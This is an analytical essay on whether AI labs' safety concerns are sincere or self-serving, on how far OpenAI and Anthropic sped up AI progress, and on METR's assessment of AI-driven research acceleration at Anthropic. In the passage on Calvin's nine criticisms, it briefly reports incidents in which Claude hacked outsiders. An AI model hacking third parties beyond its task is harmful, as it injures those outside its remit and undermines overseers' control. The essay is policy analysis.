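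There is stronger evidence that the fear is genuine. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two of his former colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

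The Future of Life Institute includes Hubinger's remark in its case against Anthropic. The remark is much better evidence of recklessness than of pretence, because it's hard to see what a marketing department would gain from it with a stock market listing perhaps weeks away.

The fear also seems to be long-standing. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes his time in a junior job at the company from October 2022 to May 2023. At lunch one day, somebody said they had all come because they were worried about "x-risk", meaning threats to humanity's existence. A teammate answered that some of them just wanted to build cool things, and an awkward pause followed. After the company provided a sushi chef, a co-founder complained on Slack that they weren't there to get rich and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Vendrov warns that he is working from memory and that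 his experience may not be typical.

The same memoir shows how easily sincere worry and ordinary business fitted together. Vendrov had hoped to help decide how AI could do the most good. Instead he found the company automating customer support to earn revenue, which would help it raise money to train bigger models and do more research. He had doubts, but he found the case for this plan very persuasive and could not win any argument against it.

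### Sincere but convenient

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to use computers, and later led an internal infrastructure team. He quit in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) starts by rejecting most of the branding charge. He thinks the founders were sincere, the company selects for altruistic people and Amodei cares immensely about the world. He is concerned about what these people's belief in themselves leads them to do.

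For Anthropic employees who think the company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead is altruistic. They then have a moral objection to a safety measure that might lose Anthropic its lead, as well as the commercial objection any company would have, and compromise becomes easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind. He thinks this helps explain why the company went from doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all, to staying near the frontier without accelerating it, to regarding progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

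The argument for staying ahead also depends on the claim that rivals would do worse. Zarkesh infers that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, because seeing them more charitably would make it harder to defend its own acceleration on safety grounds.

The incentive is also personal. People who have built their identity around altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and they have to consider it if they think better of OpenAI. Zarkesh was proud of his work and found the possibility deeply unsettling. His colleagues were intelligent and well-intentioned and shared his biases, which made the biases hard to see. He realised how motivated his reasoning had been only after he left and talked to people at other labs.

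The case for racing can depend heavily on a low opinion of rivals, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a lab thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it leads when superintelligence arrives, and 20% if its rival does. Racing would raise its chance of leading from 30% to 80%, but the extra haste would add four percentage points to the risk, whoever wins. The total risk is then 17% if the lab holds back and 16% if it races, so racing is narrowly justified. If the lab instead puts the risk from its rival leading at 15%, the total is 13.5% if it holds back and 15% if it races. Racing stops being justified once the estimate for the rival falls below 18%. Nobody can measure another company's carefulness that precisely, so people can easily believe whichever estimate suits them.

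Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his resignation post, in which he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a hubristic gamble. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help to justify pushing ahead.

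He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he is a better witness to its mood than to how it makes decisions. He left two months before his shares vested, which makes it harder to suspect him of trying to increase his own wealth, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. His testimony is also mixed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalised what was at stake, which is roughly the reason Anthropic's staff give for why they can't leave the frontier to others.

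Critics who have studied the careers of Anthropic's founders think this reasoning predates the company. In 2019, according to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, OpenAI faced the problem that larger language models might worsen the dangers it had warned about when it withheld GPT-2. Amodei argued that OpenAI should therefore scale up as fast as possible and delay the release. Some colleagues wanted to grow the models more gradually, but he insisted on using all ten thousand chips that Microsoft was about to deliver. In the critics' view, he was already making two excuses that Anthropic later used: that somebody else would soon have done it anyway, and that whoever is ahead can take the time to make the technology safe.

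Other critics have focused on what Amodei told people in private. Two early investors in Anthropic, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, got the impression from talking to him that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke to him in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build the best models for research but release only second-best ones. Anthropic ended any such policy when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. Some employees have since said that it was never an explicit commitment, only what the company was generally trying to do at the time.

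These accounts can't establish whether Amodei misled anyone, because his listeners may have mistaken a plan for a promise. They fit Zarkesh's explanation at least as well as deceit, since staff who become steadily more convinced that the world needs their company at the front can sincerely remember a promise as a preference.

The critics also noticed a change in the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic's rule was to allow for the worst case until it had sufficient evidence against it. In July 2025, Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that the technology would be impossible to control. He was treating a lack of evidence as a reason for confidence, although under the earlier rule it was a reason for caution. Such a slip is typical of motivated reasoning because it doesn't require believing anything obviously false.

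### Fear of a race as a cause of one

Ben Hoffman, a blogger, wrote *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* in 2017, when OpenAI was less than two years old. He told OpenAI's history as a sad story about good people. Some of them warned that humanity might build superintelligent AI before it knew how to control it. Others, who had money but no technical expertise, funded people they trusted to solve the problem, and the money made it worse. Everyone in Hoffman's story is sincere, and the original warning may well be right, but the way people responded to it did harm.

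Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, gave a more general account a year later in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished between the dangers of describing AI as a race, of racing, and of somebody winning. The description can do harm by itself, because a government or company that thinks it is in a race has a reason to cut corners on safety and to see possible partners as opponents. They suggested that researchers instead present AI as a shared project for the common good. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the argument to the supposed race between the United States and China for superintelligence. He found only weak evidence that China's government was running such a race, and feared that one could begin if enough people acted as though it already had.

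A simple case of two labs, each deciding whether to race or hold back, shows how a belief can rationalise racing. Suppose each lab scores the outcome at 10 if both hold back and at 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice only for a lab that puts the chance of its rival holding back above two-thirds. If both labs put that chance at 50%, both will race, and if both put it at 80%, both will hold back. The labs want the same things in both cases, and either way each will take the other's choice as proof that it was right.

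If the lone racer gets 12 instead of 8, however, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so its opinion of the other no longer matters. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as one. If that description is accurate, the race would continue until somebody imposed a rule on both labs, however well Anthropic thought of OpenAI. The charge of self-fulfilment is strongest when the labs really would prefer to slow down together.

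By the summer of 2026 there were signs that some of them would, though it's easier to praise a joint slowdown than to take part in one. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, and Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down. In September, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes in how serious the stakes are, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. A year earlier, Karnofsky had rejected the idea that the industry was full of reluctant racers, and he may have been right then.

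Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is now badly placed to notice such signs. OpenAI had recently published the perplexity losses of its base models, which measure how well a model predicts text and so roughly indicate how fast a lab is improving. Labs guard these figures closely, but OpenAI released them as a possible basis for a shared limit, with no assurance that its rivals would do the same. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", though he acknowledged that OpenAI may expect such a limit to suit it and that the figures are a poor guide to how much harm a model can do.

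As Zarkesh was finishing the letter, Amodei published an essay of about 4,000 words on pacing. *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the essay contained one sentence of appreciation for what OpenAI had done. Zarkesh hopes that the two chief executives will sit down and talk. One lukewarm sentence is little evidence of what Amodei thinks, but if each lab must be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself, small signals of trust matter a good deal.

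Public pessimism can have a similar effect. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei states flatly that others will go ahead regardless, and so rules out trying to do very much about it. Mowshowitz agrees with him about restricting chip exports but doubts that such an adversarial framing will lead to a good outcome. Other labs and governments have to take a prediction that nobody will stop more seriously from the head of a leading lab than from a blogger, because they also learn from it what he is going to do.

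This charge is easy to exaggerate. DeepMind already existed when OpenAI was founded, and companies would have competed over a technology this lucrative even if nobody had written about superintelligence. How much OpenAI's founders added to the pace is a historical question that can't be settled by examining their motives. But if they did help create the race, its existence doesn't vindicate them for having predicted it.

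### Amodei's answer

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October 2026 that Anthropic's defence of its draft bill did not address the central issue. He asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things it had done in the past year, which Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company had started designing its own chips, agreed deals for $500 billion of computing power, put Claude in the lead on 26% of its AI development tasks and spent heavily on computing to speed up AI research. It had dropped its commitment to slow down alone and written a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. It had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as a misconfiguration. The last two items were the bill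 and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

Calvin also raised a challenge that bears directly on motivated reasoning. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that he asked readers to imagine OpenAI doing the same nine things. He suggested that Anthropic's staff would have treated those actions as proof that OpenAI was putting profit before human survival.

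Amodei replied two days later in a post that *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a defence of the race to the top. He accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes and that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. He regarded the chips, the computing deals and the use of Claude in research as ordinary business from before his call for pacing, and defended the changes to the safety policies as necessary flexibility. He then listed nine of his own decisions that had been commercially costly and good for safety, and argued that they far outweighed Calvin's list. He wrote that much of what Calvin disliked was a consequence of "Anthropic's basic theory of change".

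This is a good reply to the branding charge if the sacrifices were real, because a company that cared only about its image would look for ways to improve it that required smaller sacrifices. Mowshowitz doesn't see a "nefarious scheme" behind any of the nine decisions, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases.

Amodei's list of sacrifices is a much weaker reply to Zarkesh, who also credits Anthropic with meaningful sacrifices. Zarkesh objects that the theory of change makes staying in front look like a duty, and Amodei answers Calvin by appealing to that theory. Amodei defends it by saying he has learned repeatedly that influence is greatest at the frontier. But pressure from regulators could also explain why rivals adopted similar safety frameworks, as Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics*. Amodei's list also doesn't answer Calvin's thought experiment,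 because that would require someone to judge OpenAI's costly decisions as generously as Anthropic judges its own.

### Convenient beliefs can be true

None of this shows that the founding beliefs are false. A surgeon who earns money by operating can still be right that a patient needs an operation. Similarly, OpenAI may be careless even if Anthropic's staff would like it to be.

When people have an interest in holding a belief, others can learn less from the fact that they hold it. Suppose Anthropic's staff would be 90% likely to think OpenAI careless if it were, and 60% likely to think so even if it weren't. An outsider who started at even odds and heard their opinion should move only to 60%. If the staff were unbiased, and had only a 10% chance of wrongly thinking OpenAI careless, the same opinion should move the outsider to 90%. The bias doesn't weaken the staff's arguments, because anyone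 can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it.

Disinterested opinions about AI labs are scarce. Zarkesh has reason to want his resignation to have been the right decision, and Anthropic's rivals have reason to want its reputation to suffer. Even without a disinterested opinion, outsiders can look at what the people who held these beliefs did.

### Three tests

If the founders held these beliefs years before they had customers, they probably didn't invent them to win customers. Private documents are the best evidence of this, since their writers weren't trying to impress the public. Altman's May 2015 email to Musk and the 2017 quarrel over who would control OpenAI both show people worrying about AGI when there was no product to sell. But this is stronger evidence against branding than against motivated reasoning, since a belief can start honestly and survive because it has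 become useful. Money also isn't the only reward. The chance to build what might be the most important technology in history was attractive from the start, as Vendrov's teammate admitted over lunch.

A lab that sincerely believes its reasons for racing should revise them when the evidence turns against them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and he left when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, including many who had joined for the same reason. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be evidence that its rivals had become more careful, that its lead was not making anyone safer, or that alignment was harder than it had hoped. A change of mind that goes against the lab's interests is much stronger evidence of sincerity than one that frees it to do more of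 what it wanted, and is most convincing if the lab said beforehand what would persuade it.

The satire *anthropic has solved alignment*, posted on LessWrong, depicts a company whose beliefs never restrain it when restraint would put it at a disadvantage. The company justifies accelerating by saying it has to be at the frontier to control the frontier. It justifies dropping its promise to pause by saying it can't save anyone if it goes out of business.

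The kind of sacrifice also matters. A lab that thinks its lead protects humanity can give up revenue fairly easily, because it wants revenue only to fund that lead. The harder test of how much it values caution comes when caution would let a rival overtake it. Its own theory then gives it a reason, possibly a good one, to reject caution. But a lab that rejects caution whenever its lead is at risk will behave just like one that only wants to win.

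## Whether AI would have advanced as fast without these labs

A founder can sincerely believe that a new lab does little harm by joining the race and still be wrong. The usual defence of joining is that AGI is coming regardless. Altman assumed this in his 2015 email to Musk, and Amodei made the strongest version of the claim in January 2026. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once humanity had invented the transistor, and that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast".

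The history of the transistor is relevant only to whether somebody eventually builds AGI, but a lab's entry is close to harmless only if others would have advanced nearly as fast without it.

### GPT-3 and the bet on scale

The best-documented case of possible acceleration is GPT-3, which Anthropic's future founders built at OpenAI. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Other developers had since reached 17 billion, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI jumped to 175 billion with GPT-3. The model could do tasks it had never been trained on after seeing a few examples or none, an ability that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes as surprising and mostly absent in GPT-2.

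OpenAI's rivals could have built a model like GPT-3 themselves. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examines GPT-3 and eight similar models, and finds that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power. They seem not to have realized how useful such models would be, or how predictably making them larger would improve them. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up the projects that followed. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, while Meta took two years to produce a deliberate copy of GPT-3.

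A defender of the inevitability premise can point out that seven months is a short time, and that DeepMind's researchers had begun scaling up language models before they saw GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, said GPT-3 added "an organizational push" to work already under way.

But DeepMind took seven months even though it could learn from OpenAI's results. Rethink Priorities estimated that if OpenAI had not published, it would have taken roughly another six months (90% interval of one to eighteen) for anyone else to develop a model with GPT-3's abilities or discover the scaling laws behind it. If a rival had discovered the scaling laws six months late and then needed seven months to build a model, something like GPT-3 would have arrived thirteen months later. That is probably an overestimate, given DeepMind's head start. Still, when one lab learns from another, the gap between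 them understates what the first lab contributed.

Falling costs, however, suggest that somebody else would very likely have built a model like GPT-3 before long. The computing power for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million by the same researchers' estimate, and Meta's copy cost $1.7 million in 2022. Meta used newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. A company that found OpenAI's price too high in 2020 could have waited two years and paid a seventh of it. But part of the saving came from better public knowledge and free software, some of which other researchers wrote to fill gaps that OpenAI had left in its paper.

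Costs also fall only for matching the performance of an older model. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that Amodei expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion to train that year and the next generation closer to $10 billion. Few companies can spend that much, so if a leading lab had not existed, few others could have taken its place.

### ChatGPT and the withheld Claude

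Anthropic had a chatbot months before ChatGPT was released. Perrigo writes that the company, then about fifty people, finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, although a Reuters story dates the first version to early that year. Amodei kept it for internal safety testing to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He later called this decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

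The race started anyway, partly because of Anthropic's work on Claude. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told his staff to get a chatbot out as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which carries the Reuters story, attributes this account to people familiar with the events.

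The episode is good evidence for the inevitability premise in one respect, because Anthropic held back and the public got a similar product from another company within months. But if OpenAI would otherwise have kept to a March release, Anthropic brought ChatGPT's release forward by more than three months without releasing anything itself. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had done the right thing, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

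ChatGPT had a much larger effect on Google, where managers declared a "code red" and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, redirected several teams to AI. Google gave some of the public access to its own chatbot, Bard, about four months after ChatGPT appeared (Fortune, 2023). City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* quotes Pichai as saying that in a different world Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Google had already built a conversational model, LaMDA, but he considered it too unreliable to release, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

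Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in December 2025 that the company then underinvested in it and was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. He added that "OpenAI ran with it". Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reprinted his remarks.

Brin's account deserves more weight than Pichai's, because Brin was admitting a mistake while Pichai has an obvious reason to say that Google was nearly ready. Both could still be right, since Google might have released a cautious chatbot in mid-2023 without reorganising itself around AI. Pichai himself said that when ChatGPT launched, he knew "the window had shifted". Hassabis had wanted to keep AI in the laboratory for longer, and according to Telecom Live's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*, he suddenly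 found himself steering a "ferocious" commercial race.

ChatGPT did not cause all of the AI progress that followed it. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, so it must have had some version of the model well before the ChatGPT boom. Any acceleration from the boom would have appeared in later models that companies built with the money and urgency it created.

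OpenAI thought that the timing of a single release could matter. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect "acceleration risk", which included shorter timelines and declining safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It called its forecasting method experimental, so the predictions are weak evidence of how much a delay would have mattered. But OpenAI would have had little reason to ask if it believed that others would do everything nearly as fast.

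### Coding agents and borrowed answers

OpenAI and Anthropic have each since changed plans in response to the other. In late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Anthropic got ahead in late 2025 with an update to Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and OpenAI moved more resources to its competing product, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, called the rivalry "all-out war", according to Daily Sabah.

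In February 2026, the two companies released new coding models within an hour of each other, as Tech Brew (2026) reported. This is poor evidence of acceleration, because a company that has finished a model can move its launch by a few days without building the next one any sooner. Reassigning researchers in response to a rival is more likely to change the pace of research.

Competition over coding agents may also matter more than competition over chatbots, since the labs use these agents to do AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects some of the evidence. In one comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's researchers thought the model made them about four times as productive, though the paper gives reasons to think this estimate is too high.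 OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If rivalry brought these tools forward by even a few months, it also brought forward the research the labs do with them.

A lab can unintentionally help its rivals, because they can train their own models on its model's answers, a method called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that they had turned a small Meta model into a passable assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600 by training it on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. Alpaca was far behind the frontier, but a richer company can use the same method on a larger scale.

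Distillation makes the leading lab look easier to replace than it is. Suppose a follower is six months behind while it copies the leader's answers, but would be eighteen months behind if it worked alone. An outsider who sees the six-month gap may conclude that AI progress would have been delayed by only six months if the leader had never existed, when the delay would have been eighteen months.

### Technologies that societies decline to build

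All of this assumes that several companies were going to compete for AGI in any case. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned that assumption in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), arguing that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and often holds back valuable ones out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have all largely avoided cloning people or editing their genes, without any explicit agreement, even though doing so might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

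Valuable technologies can also go undeveloped for a long time when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concluded that economic forces are weaker than people think. She also suspected that people discussing AI treat any force above zero as unlimited, reasoning as if nobody could delay AI at all because nobody can delay it forever.

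The obvious reply is that AI is more tempting to develop than anything on her list. Amodei expects it to be worth trillions of dollars a year and to have enormous military value, and he sees no way to enforce a halt on authoritarian countries. A government that gives up human cloning doesn't expect to become militarily weaker than its rivals. AI research is also harder to detect than a nuclear reactor or a genetically edited child, because a team looking for a better algorithm works at ordinary computers and can keep its results secret.

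Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, argued that chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Yet even in this very pessimistic forecast, restraint gains a year. Grace pointed out that each year of delay gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, and that people would need to use only a tiny part of that time well. She also thought regulation and public distaste often slow a technology by much more than a year or two. The point about secrecy is weaker at the frontier, where training needs data centres that are hard to hide. Amodei called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in January 2026, but by September he was calling on companies to slow down, so he can't have still thought it hopeless.

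Grace's examples show that societies can restrain a technology when laws, professional norms and public disgust all oppose it. They don't show that one founder can slow a race by staying out of it, and no such norms restrained anyone from building AGI in 2015 or 2021. A founder could agree with everything in her essay and still expect to achieve little by abstaining. But such decisions help form norms. If respected biologists who warned about human cloning had then started a cloning company, other biologists would have found it easier to do the same.

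### Estimating the months

Estimating how much one lab sped up the arrival of AGI requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without that lab. For GPT-3, one can start with its thirteen-month lead and estimate how much of it will remain when AGI arrives.

How much an early model speeds up later progress depends on what limits that progress. If each advance makes the next one possible, a model that comes thirteen months early brings everything after it forward by thirteen months. If researchers are mostly waiting for better chips, and an early model doesn't make chips improve faster, they reach the same limit at about the same date and most of the head start disappears. Assuming that between 20% and 80% of the head start survives, GPT-3 brought AGI forward by 2.6 to 10.4 months. The thirteen months include six for the missing discovery. Rethink Priorities' interval for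 that delay runs from one month to eighteen, and using its ends instead widens the range to 1.6 to 20 months.

The calculation is different for ChatGPT, because its main effect was probably on investment. Suppose a boom makes progress *k* times as fast as before, and a product launch starts the boom *d* months early. During those months, the field makes *kd* months of progress at the old speed instead of *d*. The extra progress would have taken *d*(1 − 1/*k*) months at the new speed, so AGI arrives that much sooner.

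If the boom doubled the speed of progress, and Google would have started it four months later, ChatGPT brought AGI forward by two months. Critics of Anthropic's founders guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. If it was three years, the same doubling would mean AGI was brought forward by eighteen months. Nearly all of the difference between these estimates comes from what Google would have done. The people best placed to know have a reputation to protect, and they may not know either. If Google had released a chatbot hesitantly, it might not have started a boom at all.

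It is also not obvious what a counterfactual should leave out. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and built larger models there if they had not started their own company. Without OpenAI, many of its researchers would presumably have worked at Google, perhaps more slowly and perhaps with more computing power.

Asking what would have happened without one particular lab can also miss acceleration that several labs caused together. Suppose two labs each reach a milestone in 2025 that nobody else would have reached before 2028. Together they bring it forward by at least three years, but the founders of each can truthfully say that their lab made no difference to the date, because the other lab would still have reached the milestone in 2025.

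## Whether building early kept the takeoff slow

OpenAI argued in 2023 that if it built AGI early, there would be less spare computing power to use when a breakthrough came, so the takeoff would be slower. Nearly four years later, people can compare that argument with what has happened to chip supply and the pace of research.

### The supply of chips

If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a lab with a fixed budget can buy 32 times as much after ten years. But budgets have grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2024 that the computing power used in frontier training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Anthropic's 2023 guess of a thousandfold increase over five years also works out to about fourfold a year.

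If a lab's computing power quadruples every year, it is 32 times as large after two and a half years, so a lab that could run 1,000 copies of an AI researcher at the start could then run 32,000. A delay of two and a half years therefore adds as much hardware as a ten-year delay would on a fixed budget, where computing power grows by 41% a year. Even if the lab builds AGI early, its AI workforce then quadruples every year, which gives people much less time to adapt than 41% growth would.

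The world's stock of AI chips may grow more slowly than the largest training runs, because a lab can also enlarge a run by using a greater share of existing chips. But even if the stock only triples each year, it grows 32-fold in just over three years.

Altman wanted more chips to be made sooner. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip-making capacity. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Anthropic has since agreed computing deals worth as much as Stargate.

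OpenAI had wanted to reach AGI while chips were still scarce, but its chief executive was now trying to end the scarcity. Critics saw this as a contradiction, as in the essay *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*. In their view, the labs gave up years of preparation to avoid an overhang, then recreated it by expanding the chip supply.

The labs' defenders can reply that computing power in use is not an overhang. If labs use each new chip as it arrives, the chip makes existing AI somewhat better or cheaper, and society sees the improvement.

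That is a good reply to the claim that chips are lying idle, but labs can move chips from one use to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains a small natural experiment. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its new model Astra after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. By those figures, the total fell by only about 2%.

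OpenAI concluded that computing power "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive, and the same is presumably true when a new method arrives. A lab that learned to automate research much better could move chips away from weaker models in days, and from paying customers somewhat more slowly. Even if none of those chips had been idle, the size of the jump would then depend on how much more the new method could achieve with them.

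Something like this may already have happened on a modest scale. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The labs had enough chips to exploit the new method quickly. But that larger stock of chips came from years of spending that the labs themselves had encouraged, so building early did not keep the stock from growing.

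### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on the speed of research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

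Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR's chart, which 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reproduces, shows the yearly gain rising from about 15 points to about 29. METR's central estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

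Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look like acceleration.

An estimate that can fall to 1.1 would be weak evidence by itself. METR settled on a figure near two partly because of other evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that the information could speed up other developers. The redactions are consistent with Anthropic's long-standing policy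 on capability research, but they leave outsiders unable to check whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company can speed up without help from AI, for example by buying more chips. In the spring of 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun, because the apparent jump with Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused it. METR is now confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, although Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

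METR's very uncertain guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, since 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more ideas with AI.

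In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Self-reports like these are unreliable. METR (2026) had objected in May that an earlier Anthropic survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk. But even if staff did work twelve times faster, overall progress could be only twice as fast.

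Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes to work that AI makes twelve times faster, and the other half goes to waiting for training runs and making decisions, which AI cannot speed up. The slow half still takes as long as before, so the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times faster. If AI then made half of that slow work twelve times faster too, the whole process would be 3.2 times faster than it was originally. A modest extension of what AI can do may therefore have a large effect on the pace.

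That work is still substantial. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Anthropic's threshold

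In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

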